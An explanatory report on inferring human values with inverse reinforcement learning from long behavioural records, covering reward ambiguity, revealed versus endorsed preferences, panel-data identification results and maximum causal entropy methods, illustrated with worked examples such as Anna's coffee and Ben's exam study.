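# Learning human values from long-term behavioural records with inverse reinforcement learning

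## What does it mean to learn values from a behavioural record?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas IRL starts with behaviour and searches for a score that would explain it. The methods interest researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making artificial intelligence act in keeping with human values, because nobody knows how to write human values down as a score, but human behaviour can be observed. Most observation so far has been brief, recording a person on one occasion through a survey, a rating or an hour of watching. It is an open question whether records that follow the same people for months or years would reveal their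 values better, and the answer depends a good deal on what "values" and "better" mean.

### The inverse problem

Take one person, Anna, who decides every afternoon whether to drink coffee. The standard description of such a repeated decision is a Markov decision process. In the form that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the process has five parts:

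- the situations Anna can be in, here rested or tired;
- the actions open to her, coffee or no coffee;
- the transition probabilities, which say how today's action affects tomorrow's situation. Suppose coffee leaves her tired the next day with probability 0.6 and going without leaves her tired with probability 0.2, however she slept the night before;
- the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Suppose a coffee is worth 1 to her and a tired day costs her 3;
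- the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each day she has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the odds for tomorrow depend only on today's situation and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Coffee every afternoon" is a policy, and so is "coffee on nine tired afternoons in ten and on four rested ones in ten". A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that follows, for instance one week of Anna's afternoons. The worth of a policy π, starting from situation s, is the discounted total reward she can expect from it:

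V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

An optimal policy maximises this total. For Anna, coffee today is worth 1 but raises the chance of a tired day tomorrow by 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 3 × β, or 1.2β. With β at 0.9, the loss is 1.08 and she does better without coffee. If β is 0.5, so that tomorrow counts only half as much as today, the loss drops to 0.6 and she does better with coffee.

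In the inverse problem, an observer sees the afternoons, knows or estimates the transition probabilities, and has to find the reward function. Suppose Anna drinks coffee every day. That fits a short-sighted person (β = 0.5) for whom a tired day carries a penalty of 3. It also fits a patient person (β = 0.9) for whom a tired day carries a penalty of 2, since the penalty for a coffee is then 0.72. It even fits a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced IRL, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The paper suggested a rule of thumb, which was to pick the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. One of the main disputes about the approach is how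 far a longer record can shrink the set.

An observer could avoid the problem by copying Anna's policy without inferring her reasons. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and it does not require assuming that she is pursuing anything. But a copied policy is of little use once her circumstances change, for example when her office starts serving decent decaf. With a reward function, the observer can add the new option to the decision process and solve it again. Economists have long wanted to predict behaviour under changed circumstances too, and they work on nearly the same inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history offers little basis for predicting the effect of a tax cut. A team of economists therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences from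 their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do, and how well off they would be, under other rates.

### From a robot watching breakfast to human values

Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach a machine a skill by showing it an expert, and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later proposed a form of IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, in a short essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. His example was a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and so learns how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. The robot learns what its owner wants so that it can help, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell has also expressed the idea as three principles for a robot: its only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what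 those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the proposal as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. The human therefore has a reason to teach, which is missing from classical IRL, where the person acts as if nobody were watching. A recording of daily life is closer to the classical case, since Anna drinks her coffee because she wants it and not to demonstrate anything.

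Russell did not expect this to be easy. In the Edge essay, he wrote that humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". But he was hopeful, partly because there is so much evidence. Most of what people have written or filmed concerns human actions and what other people thought of them.

### Choices, reward and endorsed values

Weakness of will exposes a gap in the proposal. Anna's coffees are choices, and the reward function is a hypothesis that explains them, given some behavioural model. A behavioural model is an assumption about how reward leads to action. Her endorsed values, which are distinct from both the choices and the reward function, are what she would stand by if she were well informed and had thought it over. She may have decided long ago that she would rather sleep well, and still go to the coffee machine at four o'clock. IRL outputs a reward function, but on most accounts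 the goal of alignment is to follow endorsed values or something close to them.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what behaviour shows the person to prefer), informed preferences, interests, or values in the moral sense. Inference from observed behaviour falls under revealed preferences, which Gabriel thinks are a poor target. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. Some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and some are malicious. People also learn to want less when they have had little, so their choices understate what they would ask for in better conditions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences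 are not enough.

Endorsed values are closest to what Gabriel calls informed preferences. Gabriel points out that aiming for these has a drawback, because someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences that behaviour shows, and the filter does not come from the behaviour. Behaviour can still serve as evidence of values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values without being the target.

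A reward function can also be accurate and still leave out the reasons behind a person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can assign high values to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it doesn't represent that she wants the first because of the second. An IRL system that observed her at the clinic might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

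Endorsement can also depend on when it is judged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures it by a person's dissatisfaction with a course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at a chosen time T. Dissatisfaction is high if, given those preferences, the person would have preferred some readily available alternative. Anna might judge those afternoons more harshly at sixty, with a heart condition, than at thirty.

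Much of the alignment literature does not discuss this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Their sample probably overrepresents such papers, since they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback. They also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure is uncertain because their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time.

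Sotala (2016) tries to connect reward with values in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starting from what preferences alone leave out. An addict can want a drug and also want not to want it. The brain processes wanting and liking separately, so a person can crave something that gives no pleasure. A list of preferences also doesn't explain how those preferences change.

The proposal then borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, where reward is what a situation yields immediately and a situation's value is the reward a learner can expect to reach from there. A brain that learns this way has to group situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that human values are such groupings. They are concepts that cover situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that the person has come to prize for their own sake. The brain would store a concept's value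 as the good or bad feeling the concept carries. For Anna, "a quiet break with a colleague" might be such a concept, built up over hundreds of pleasant afternoons in which the coffee was usually present but mattered little.

Sotala admits that the account does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as Anna does at four o'clock. Sotala also calls putting liking ahead of wanting a preliminary conjecture, and the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. The theory is relevant here because it traces values to past rewards. If it is right, some of the evidence about a person's values lies in their past, and a single observation would miss it.

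### Snapshots and records

A behavioural record is a time-ordered log of what one identified person did, and in what circumstances, over weeks to years. Two years of data on what Anna did each afternoon and how she slept would be a behavioural record. In this report, a snapshot is evidence about a person's preferences gathered on one occasion, such as a survey asking Anna how much she likes coffee, a set of pairwise choices or one short observation.

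The usual way of training language models on people's judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs on snapshots. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it. Developers then fit a reward model r to many such comparisons, commonly with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

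P(labeller prefers A to B) = e^r(x,A) / ( e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B) )

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it fairly close to its starting point.

This is already inference from choices to a reward function, so RLHF and IRL are closely related. Russell described IRL as the sequential form of preference elicitation, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) formalised the connection in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They also noted that methods such as customer surveys concern static choices, whereas IRL deals with someone acting in an environment that changes as a result. A labeller who prefers response A just moves on to the next pair, but Anna's coffee today affects her sleep and therefore how she gets through tomorrow.

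In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert lists the weaknesses of comparison data. Preferences drift during and after labelling, they depend on context and framing, and the reward model reduces their many dimensions to one number. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A single comparison can't show which it was. A long record might help if a person keeps making sacrifices for a commitment and soon drops a whim, though a habit can also involve sacrifices and last for years.

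Switching from comparisons to IRL does not by itself provide long records. In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans pointed out that people often put up with unpleasant work for a distant goal, such as when a student revises every night for an exam. They argued that coherent data on one person over a long period (panel data, as economists call it) would help researchers infer such goals. But alignment researchers mostly had, and could expect to have, short observations of many different people.

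### What would count as better

If someone collected the long records, a reward function inferred from two years of Anna's behaviour could improve on a questionnaire in any of three ways. It could come closer to the values she endorses. It could better predict what she will do in a new situation, such as her first week in an office without a coffee machine. Or it could help an assistant that shops for her and arranges her afternoons make decisions that serve her better.

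Success on one count does not guarantee success on another. An assistant might predict every coffee correctly, keep the cupboard full, and so help Anna continue a habit she wishes she would stop. Good decisions do not always require the right reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine learning from an expert can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward function. That guarantee covers only matching the expert, and Anna needs more than that. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis went further in their experiments by inferring the preferences of agents that acted imperfectly, then finding policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own behaviour had.

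They could check the result because they knew the agents' true preferences. Nobody has that knowledge about a living person. We can still easily test prediction by hiding the last six months of Anna's record and seeing how well the inferred reward function forecasts them, preferably across some change in her life. For endorsed values, and for decisions made on her behalf, the natural check is to ask Anna what she thinks on reflection. Her answer, like a survey response, records her view at one moment, so a trial comparing long records with surveys may well need a careful survey to judge the results.

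## What can a long record show that a snapshot cannot?

A second day of data on Anna makes it possible to compare her with herself, which a day of data on someone else does not. Economists and statisticians worked out much of what such comparisons can establish before anyone proposed IRL, mostly while studying jobs and accidents. Their results are relevant to IRL because, as Rawat and Rust show, economists' models of repeated choice and current IRL methods use the same formula for the probability of each action.

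### Seeing the same people twice

The usual alternative to panel data is repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the difference with an election. Suppose Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support in the polls rises by two percentage points. Most campaign polls question new people each time, so the rise could mean that 2% of voters moved from Trump to Clinton, or that 6% moved to her and 4% moved away. A pollster who had questioned the same voters before and after the speech could count the moves in each direction.

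The same difficulty arises with everyday behaviour. Imagine three populations, in each of which half the people exercise on any given day:

- in population A, the same half always exercise and the other half never do;
- in population B, everyone tosses a fair coin each morning to decide;
- in population C, everyone repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.9.

| Population | Exercise on a given day | Exercise on both of two consecutive days | Average number of switches in 30 days |
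|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B (coin) | 50% | 25% | 14.5 |
| C (habit) | 50% | 45% | 2.9 |

A survey about a single day cannot distinguish the populations, however many people answer it. A second day is enough to pick out B, but A and C still look similar because nine in ten of the people in C who exercise on the first day do so again on the second. Over 30 days the difference becomes clear, because people in A never switch and people in C switch about three times. About 5% of the people in C still go the whole month without switching, and an observer who watched only them would mistake them for members of A.

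An IRL system would need different reward functions for these populations. For A, the reward functions must make exercise worth the effort for half the people and not for the rest. For C, one reward function can fit everyone if it includes a bonus for doing what they did the day before. The difference also matters for helping people. If an assistant persuades a person in C to exercise today instead of resting, the chance that the person exercises a week from now rises from about 40% to about 60%. A person in A who was persuaded in the same way would return to their usual behaviour tomorrow.

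Few people are as regular as the members of A. A more realistic version is a population D, in which half the people exercise on 94.7% of days and the other half on 5.3%, and each person's chance of exercising doesn't depend on what they did the day before. Two days of data cannot distinguish D from C, because 45% of people in both populations exercise on both days. The average number of switches between exercise and rest in a month is also the same, but the order of events differs. Over three days, each of the three ways to exercise exactly twice occurs in 2.5% of D. In C, 4.5% of people exercise on only the first two days, 4.5% on only the last two, and 0.5% on only the first and third. When people in C stop exercising, they stop for ten days on average, whereas an active person in D usually misses a single day. Over a year, the active people in D still exercise on about 95% of days, while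 nearly everyone in C exercises on between a third and two thirds of days.

### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists distinguish heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people, from state dependence, meaning the effect of a person's past actions on their present choices. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, observes that people who have been unemployed, or have had an accident, are more likely than others to have the same experience again. One explanation, which he calls true state dependence, is that the experience changed their preferences, the prices they face or the options open to them. The other is that they were always more prone to the event, for reasons nobody measured, which produces what he calls spurious state dependence. A short-term jobs programme can have lasting benefits if a spell of unemployment itself makes another more likely, but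 otherwise the benefits end with the programme.

Heckman pictures each person drawing a ball from an urn in every period, with a red ball meaning that the event occurs. Under heterogeneity, people have urns with different contents and always put the ball back. Under state dependence, everybody starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to it. A snapshot of the draws reveals very little about the urns. Heckman cites a 1973 comment by the economist Ben-Porath, who noticed that the number of married women working at a given time fits two extreme accounts equally well. Either all the women have the same chance of working, as in population B, or some always work and others never do, as in A.

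It is easy to mistake heterogeneity for habit even with panel data. In population D, yesterday's choice has no effect on today's. Yet 90% of the people who exercised yesterday exercise today, compared with 10% of those who rested. An analyst who pools everyone and regresses today's exercise on yesterday's will estimate an effect of 80 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. In its simplest form, Heckman's remedy is to give each person a baseline of their own:

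d(i, t) = φ(i) + δ × (number of earlier periods in which i worked) + U(i, t)

Here d(i, t) is 1 if person i works in period t and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is the person's baseline, and U(i, t) is chance. The coefficient δ measures state dependence. Estimating a separate baseline for each person requires more than one observation per person, so the method needs a panel.

Heckman applied a more elaborate version to white married American women, using seven years of data from the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics. In it, a woman works if she expects more lifetime utility from working than from not working. The difference in utility depends on measured characteristics such as education and number of children, on her past work, and on unmeasured influences. About 80% of the women aged 45 to 59 worked in either every year of a three-year stretch or none, so this group resembled A or D far more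 than B. But the order of events also mattered. Among the women aged 30 to 44, 24 worked in 1968 and 1969 but not in 1970, 20 worked in 1969 and 1970 but not in 1968, and only five worked in 1968 and 1970 but not in 1969. If each woman had a fixed probability of working in any year, the three patterns would be about equally common.

Heckman found that past work raised the older women's chance of working now, even after allowing for unmeasured differences, but the effect was weak for the younger women. Estimates that handled the unmeasured differences badly greatly exaggerated the influence of past work. These differences also changed over time. Among the older women, their correlation was about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 across two years. A trait that looks fixed in a short panel may therefore fade over a longer one.

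These results rest on the strong assumptions that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution and that a year of past work has the same effect whenever it took place. Limited computing power restricted the analysis to three observations per woman. The panel also began in the middle of the women's lives, so Heckman had to predict their earlier work from other information. A behavioural record of an adult has the same problem, because most of the person's habits formed before the record began.

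Hidden influences that change over time are harder to distinguish from habit than fixed ones. Suppose the people in another population have no habits, but each has a hidden circumstance, such as a sore knee or a busy spell at work, that determines whether they exercise and persists from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Their exercise records would look exactly like population C's, however long they ran. To separate habit from circumstance, an observer would have to record the circumstance itself or see what happens after an outside interruption, such as a gym closing for a week. Heckman's model can separate the two only by relying on its assumptions and measured variables.

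Even true state dependence is ambiguous evidence about values. Past work might lead to more work because it raised a woman's wage, because she had already gone through the expense and effort of entering the job market, or because she came to like working. Only the last is a change in what she wants, and Heckman's data are consistent with several such explanations.

### How many observations are enough?

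Suppose a population contains a limited number of types of decision maker, each with its own policy, and researchers want to recover the policies and the share of people who follow each one. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, worked out how many periods of observation per person are enough. In a simple case, three periods are enough if people's circumstances evolve in the same way for every type and take at least as many different values as there are types. Changes in circumstances must also affect the types' choices in sufficiently different ways. When past choices influence present ones, six periods are enough, provided that the influence reaches back only one period and each type's policy stays the same over time.

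The six-period result works by comparing people whose pasts cannot explain their differences. One such group is the people who rested on days 1, 3 and 5. If they are all of one type, what they did on day 2 gives no information about what they did on day 4, because their choices depend on the past only through the previous day, and they all rested on day 3. If those who exercised on day 2 are still more likely than the others to exercise on day 4, the group must contain more than one type.

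Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument, which many economists had relied on. Suppose the calculation shows that after a rest day one type exercises with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. A second calculation, for people who exercised on days 1, 3 and 5, gives 0.3 and 0.8. The argument does not establish which number in the second pair belongs to which type. If 0.2 goes with 0.3, the population consists of a sedentary type and an active type, both with mild habits. If 0.2 goes with 0.8, one type is strongly habitual and the other tends to alternate. Without the correct pairing, we cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from differences between people and how much from habit.

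Higgins and Jochmans closed it by also using the days on which people move between rest and exercise, and their proof needs only four observations per person. It has three conditions:

- after any given action, the types' probabilities for the next action differ enough that no type's behaviour is a mixture of the others' (in technical terms, they are linearly independent);
- for each action, some route that leads away from it and back, or straight back to it, distinguishes every pair of types by its probability;
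- there is one action that every type can connect with each of the others by some sequence of steps.

Population A fails the last condition because its members never change what they do. This matters little, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and anyone can recognise A by eye.

If behaviour depends on the past p periods instead of only the last one, the method needs 3 + p observations, so a habit with a memory of a week would need ten days. Longer panels can also accommodate more types. With r possible actions and an even number of observations T, the method can handle at most r^((T−2)/2) types. If each day is recorded as exercise or rest, the limit is two types in four days, 16 in ten days and 16,384 in 30 days. More detail can make up for a shorter record, since four days allow up to ten types if the observer distinguishes ten activities.

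The theorems describe what researchers could learn from a few observations, such as four or ten, of each of an unlimited number of people. Researchers could use these to recover the mix of types in the population, but an assistant that serves Anna needs to know which type she is. Suppose half the population exercises with probability 0.6 each day and the other half with probability 0.4. Guessing a person's type from one day gives the right answer 60% of the time. A week raises this to 71%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 days, during which the person's rule has to stay the same. Much of the value of a long record therefore comes from what it shows about one person.

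### Return times as evidence of benefit

A record can show that Anna's past actions affect her present ones without showing whether they made her better off. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question for users of online platforms. Most platforms choose what to show people by predicting engagement, such as likes and time spent watching. But people also keep scrolling on impulse, and a platform can mistake this overconsumption for enjoyment, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in a summary of an earlier model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore look at when people return instead of how long they stay, which requires a record of more than one session.

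Their model assumes that every session makes further visits more likely, in two ways. One is a momentary pull, which they call moreishness, and the other is lasting benefit, or utility. If earlier sessions took place at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the rate of new visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ_k [ m_k d₁ e^(−d₁(t − t_k)) + u_k d₂ e^(−d₂(t − t_k)) ]

The constant μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of earlier sessions. For session k, m_k is the strength of the pull and u_k is the size of the benefit. The constants d₁ and d₂ set how fast these two effects fade. Statisticians use this kind of model, called a Hawkes process, to describe earthquakes, where one event also tends to trigger others.

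Suppose one session has a pull of 0.4 and no benefit, and another has a benefit of 0.4 and no pull. Let d₁ be 4 and d₂ be 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and measure time in days. Each session directly triggers 0.4 further visits on average, so counting the visits does not distinguish them. But just after the session, the pull adds 1.6 visits per day to the rate and the benefit adds only 0.4. A day later the pull adds 0.03 and the benefit 0.15. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the standard method of maximum likelihood recovers both effects, under these assumptions:

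- the pull and the benefit fade at different speeds, with the pull fading faster;
- the platform knows the features of every item, and the pull and benefit of a session depend linearly on its features, with weights that are particular to the user;
- the content of a session does not depend on when the user visited before;
- sessions vary enough to cover every feature, and at least one stretch of time exists in which the feed would be the same whenever the user arrived.

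The assumption about content is doubtful for real platforms, which adjust what they show according to how people have used them. The assumption about fading matters more. The proof only separates a fast effect from a slow one. The paper assumes that the slow effect is benefit, citing some evidence that people tend to stay with services that are useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not cover long-term addiction. Anna's afternoon coffee has brought her back for years, and the method would count that in the coffee's favour whether or not she wishes she could stop. Heckman's problem also applies here. If Anna visits a news site more often for a month because of an election, and the model treats her underlying rate μ as constant, it may attribute the extra visits to the lasting benefit of earlier sessions.

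Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same model, so the tests show how well it works if the model is true. The method recovered the simulated user's preferences, and recommendations based on estimated benefit achieved the highest benefit possible in the set-up. Once pull and benefit were even slightly opposed, recommendations based on the two combined, which stood in for engagement, achieved little more than half that benefit. When pull and benefit faded at the same speed, the method could not tell them apart. The experiment that varied the fading speeds used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten sessions a day. A platform could pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would then learn the group's preferences rather than one person's.

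A long absence can also have a harmless explanation. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as declining with extended use, even when the recommendations are good. A reader who stays away for a week may have got nothing out of the last visit, or may just have had enough for now.

### Length without variety

All these methods depend on something in the record changing. Suppose Anna can buy a coffee for €2 every afternoon, and does so 73% of the time. In the formula that developers use for labellers' comparisons, this corresponds to an advantage of one point for buying. A coffee might be worth three points to her and each euro one point, or the coffee might be worth five points and each euro two. Both explanations give an advantage of one point, so a thousand afternoons at €2 would give a very precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A fortnight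 at €4 would distinguish them much better, because she would buy about four coffees under the first explanation and probably one or none under the second.

Habit further reduces the information in a long record, because each day partly repeats the one before. With a thousand days of data from a person in population C, we can estimate that person's long-run rate of exercise only about as precisely as we could with 111 days from someone in B.

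The theorems contain the same requirement in formal terms. Three periods are enough for Kasahara and Shimotsu because people's circumstances change and different types of people respond differently to those changes. Agarwal and colleagues need sessions that cover every feature. If every session contained the same mixture of news and comedy, no number of visits would show which one the user was coming back for.

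For human values, the variety has to extend across different parts of life. *Data for IRL*, a research summary from a summer programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, compares a discussion of nuclear disarmament with one about Covid-19 measures. Safety matters in both, though people express it differently. Personal freedom is at stake only in the second, so a record of someone debating only disarmament could not show how that person weighs safety against freedom. A longer record can also include an event that a shorter one would miss. In the summary's example, a person who normally cares about not hurting others takes a drug and becomes aggressive. If the recording starts after the drug, the aggression looks like an expression of the person's values. A recording that starts earlier includes both the cause and the sober behaviour for comparison.

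## How is a reward function computed from a record?

Most IRL methods start with a guess at the reward function, then repeatedly predict how someone with that reward function would behave, compare the prediction with the record and adjust the guess. Prediction takes the most computation, because what a person does today depends on what they can expect tomorrow, the day after and so on.

### Features and weights

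A reward function could assign a separate number to every combination of situation and action, but few records contain enough days to estimate so many numbers. Researchers therefore usually describe situations and actions by a limited set of measurable features f₁ to f_K, and write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(s, a) = w₁ f₁(s, a) + w₂ f₂(s, a) + … + w_K f_K(s, a)

Anna's features could be "drinks a coffee" and "is tired", with weights of 1 and −3. The researcher chooses the features, and the computation finds the weights. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes each stretch of road using features including its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. A neural network can replace the weighted sum and learn useful features, but the resulting reward function is harder to interpret.

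The researcher must also specify the situations the person can be in and the actions available, and mistakes here distort the weights. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. In their formulation, a situation during an ordinary day includes the person's location, the time, the money and energy left, the commitments met and outstanding, and the household's circumstances.

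### From rewards to probabilities

The usual behavioural model is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the actions' expected value. Three equations turn a reward function into these probabilities:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/α) log Σ_a exp( α Q(s, a) )

π(a | s) = exp( α [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] )

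Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a now and then acting as the person usually does. It equals today's reward plus the discounted worth of tomorrow's situation, averaged over the situations that might follow. V(s) is the worth of being in situation s before choosing an action. The number α measures the person's rationality. When α is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always taking the best action.

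The first two lines together form the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest of the Q values. In the soft version, it is slightly more than the largest. For example, when α is 1, two options with Q values of 3 and 0 give a V(s) of 3.05. If there are only two options and no future to consider, the probabilities are the same as in the formula for labellers' comparisons.

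If the decision problem has a last day, one can solve the equations backwards from that day. Otherwise the standard approach is to guess V, use the right-hand side to compute a new guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β, so convergence can be slow for patient people, whose β is close to 1. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, halving the error can take 69 rounds.

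Doubling α and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often set α to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a variant for several people who share one reward function but differ in rationality. In this variant, the researcher fixes each person's α before fitting the rewards.

### Two explanations of a studious week

Ben, a student, has an exam on the morning after next. Suppose that an evening of studying costs him 1, that resting is worth 0, and that passing is worth 4 but takes two evenings of study. His rationality is 1 and he does not discount. We can work backwards from the exam:

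1. If Ben studied on evening 1, then studying on evening 2 is worth −1 + 4 = 3 and resting is worth 0. He studies with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953, and the evening as a whole is worth log(e³ + 1) = 3.049.
2. If he rested on evening 1, he can no longer pass. Studying on evening 2 is worth −1 and resting 0, so he studies with probability 0.269 and the evening is worth 0.313.
3. On evening 1, studying is therefore worth −1 + 3.049 = 2.049 and resting 0.313. The difference is 1.735, and he studies with probability 0.850.

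The evenings after the exam are worth the same to him whatever he did before it, so they cancel out.

A rival hypothesis is that Ben doesn't care about the exam but enjoys studying, which gives him a reward of 1.735 per evening. He would then study with the same probability, 0.850, every evening. Suppose he studies on the first two evenings and rests on the third.

| Evening | Ben's action | Probability if he is working for the exam | Probability if he enjoys studying | Odds in favour of the exam, so far |
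|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | studies | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | studies | 0.953 | 0.850 | 1.12 to 1 |
| 3, after the exam | rests | 0.731 | 0.150 | 5.5 to 1 |

Two evenings of hard work barely distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict them. The evening off is much more informative. If Ben had studied again on evening 3, the odds would have been about 2.8 to 1 that he enjoys studying. To show what someone is working towards, a record must continue after they reach the goal. A record of only the week before the exam would show Ben studying under either hypothesis.

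The odds compare only these two hypotheses. A student who enjoys studying but tires of it would also take the third evening off, and we would need a longer stretch without exams to see him start studying again.

### Adjusting the weights

In practice researchers do not compare two ready-made reward functions but search over all possible weights. The most popular method is maximum causal entropy IRL. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it looks for a policy that reproduces the feature totals in the record, such as the average number of evenings studied per exam. Many policies do, so the method picks the one that is otherwise as random as possible. Formally, it maximises the causal entropy

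H(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t β^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

subject to the condition that, for every feature k,

E_π[ Σ_t β^t f_k(s_t, a_t) ] = F_k

where F_k is the average discounted total of feature k in the record. To solve a problem of this kind, mathematicians attach a penalty to each condition and look for the penalties that make all the conditions hold. Here the penalties turn out to be the reward weights, and the policy is Boltzmann-rational with a rationality of 1.

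One can reach the same answer by looking for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the choices in a trajectory, then

∂ℓ/∂w_k = F_k − E_πw[ Σ_t β^t f_k(s_t, a_t) ]

where πw is the policy that follows from the current weights. The right-hand side is the observed total minus the predicted one. If the person in the record studies more than the model predicts, the weight on studying goes up. Each round consists of solving the soft Bellman equation backwards in time, running the resulting policy forwards to get the predicted totals, and changing the weights in proportion to the differences.

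Suppose Ben really is working for his exams, and a long record shows that he studies on an average of 1.70 of the two evenings before each exam and passes 81% of the time. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts one evening of study and a 25% pass rate, so both weights rise. After four rounds (each adding the full difference between the record and the prediction), both are close to 1. The model now predicts about the right amount of studying, 1.71 evenings, but a pass rate of only 75%, so the weight on passing keeps rising. This makes the model predict too much studying, and the weight on studying starts to fall. After a few hundred rounds the weights settle near −1 and 4. The search cannot get stuck at a wrong answer because, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the fitting problem is convex when the reward is linear in the weights.

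The method can still give a misleading answer if a feature is missing. If the researcher had left out the exam, the model would have had to match only the 1.70 evenings, and the weight on studying would have come out at +1.735, which is the rival hypothesis. This model would have fit the one remaining feature perfectly, and the researcher could have found the mistake only by checking the pass rate, which the model puts at 72%.

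Where each recording ends also affects how much data is needed. If every recording stops at the exam, it takes about 86 exams for the standard error of the weight on studying to fall to half the weight's size, which is roughly when one can be confident that Ben dislikes studying. Recording one evening after each exam reduces this to about 17 exams.

Researchers developed early versions of the method largely with data from drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, reviewed their model of route preferences and added preliminary experiments on how people use their time. The original form maximised the entropy, or randomness, of whole trajectories, including events outside the person's control. Gleave and Toyer show that this creates a bias towards risky actions. Suppose Anna can choose between a certain outcome and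 a coin toss with the same average reward. The toss adds randomness, so the original form predicts that she chooses it two times in three. Maximising causal entropy instead counts only the randomness in her choices, which gives the toss a probability of one half.

### The same computation in economics

Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart to IRL, explains apparently random behaviour differently. It assumes that people always choose the best option but know things the observer does not. For example, if a friend has a birthday on evening 2, resting is worth more to Ben than the record suggests. Economists represent this by adding a hidden bonus or penalty to the value of each action. Rawat and Rust show that if these bonuses and penalties follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form.

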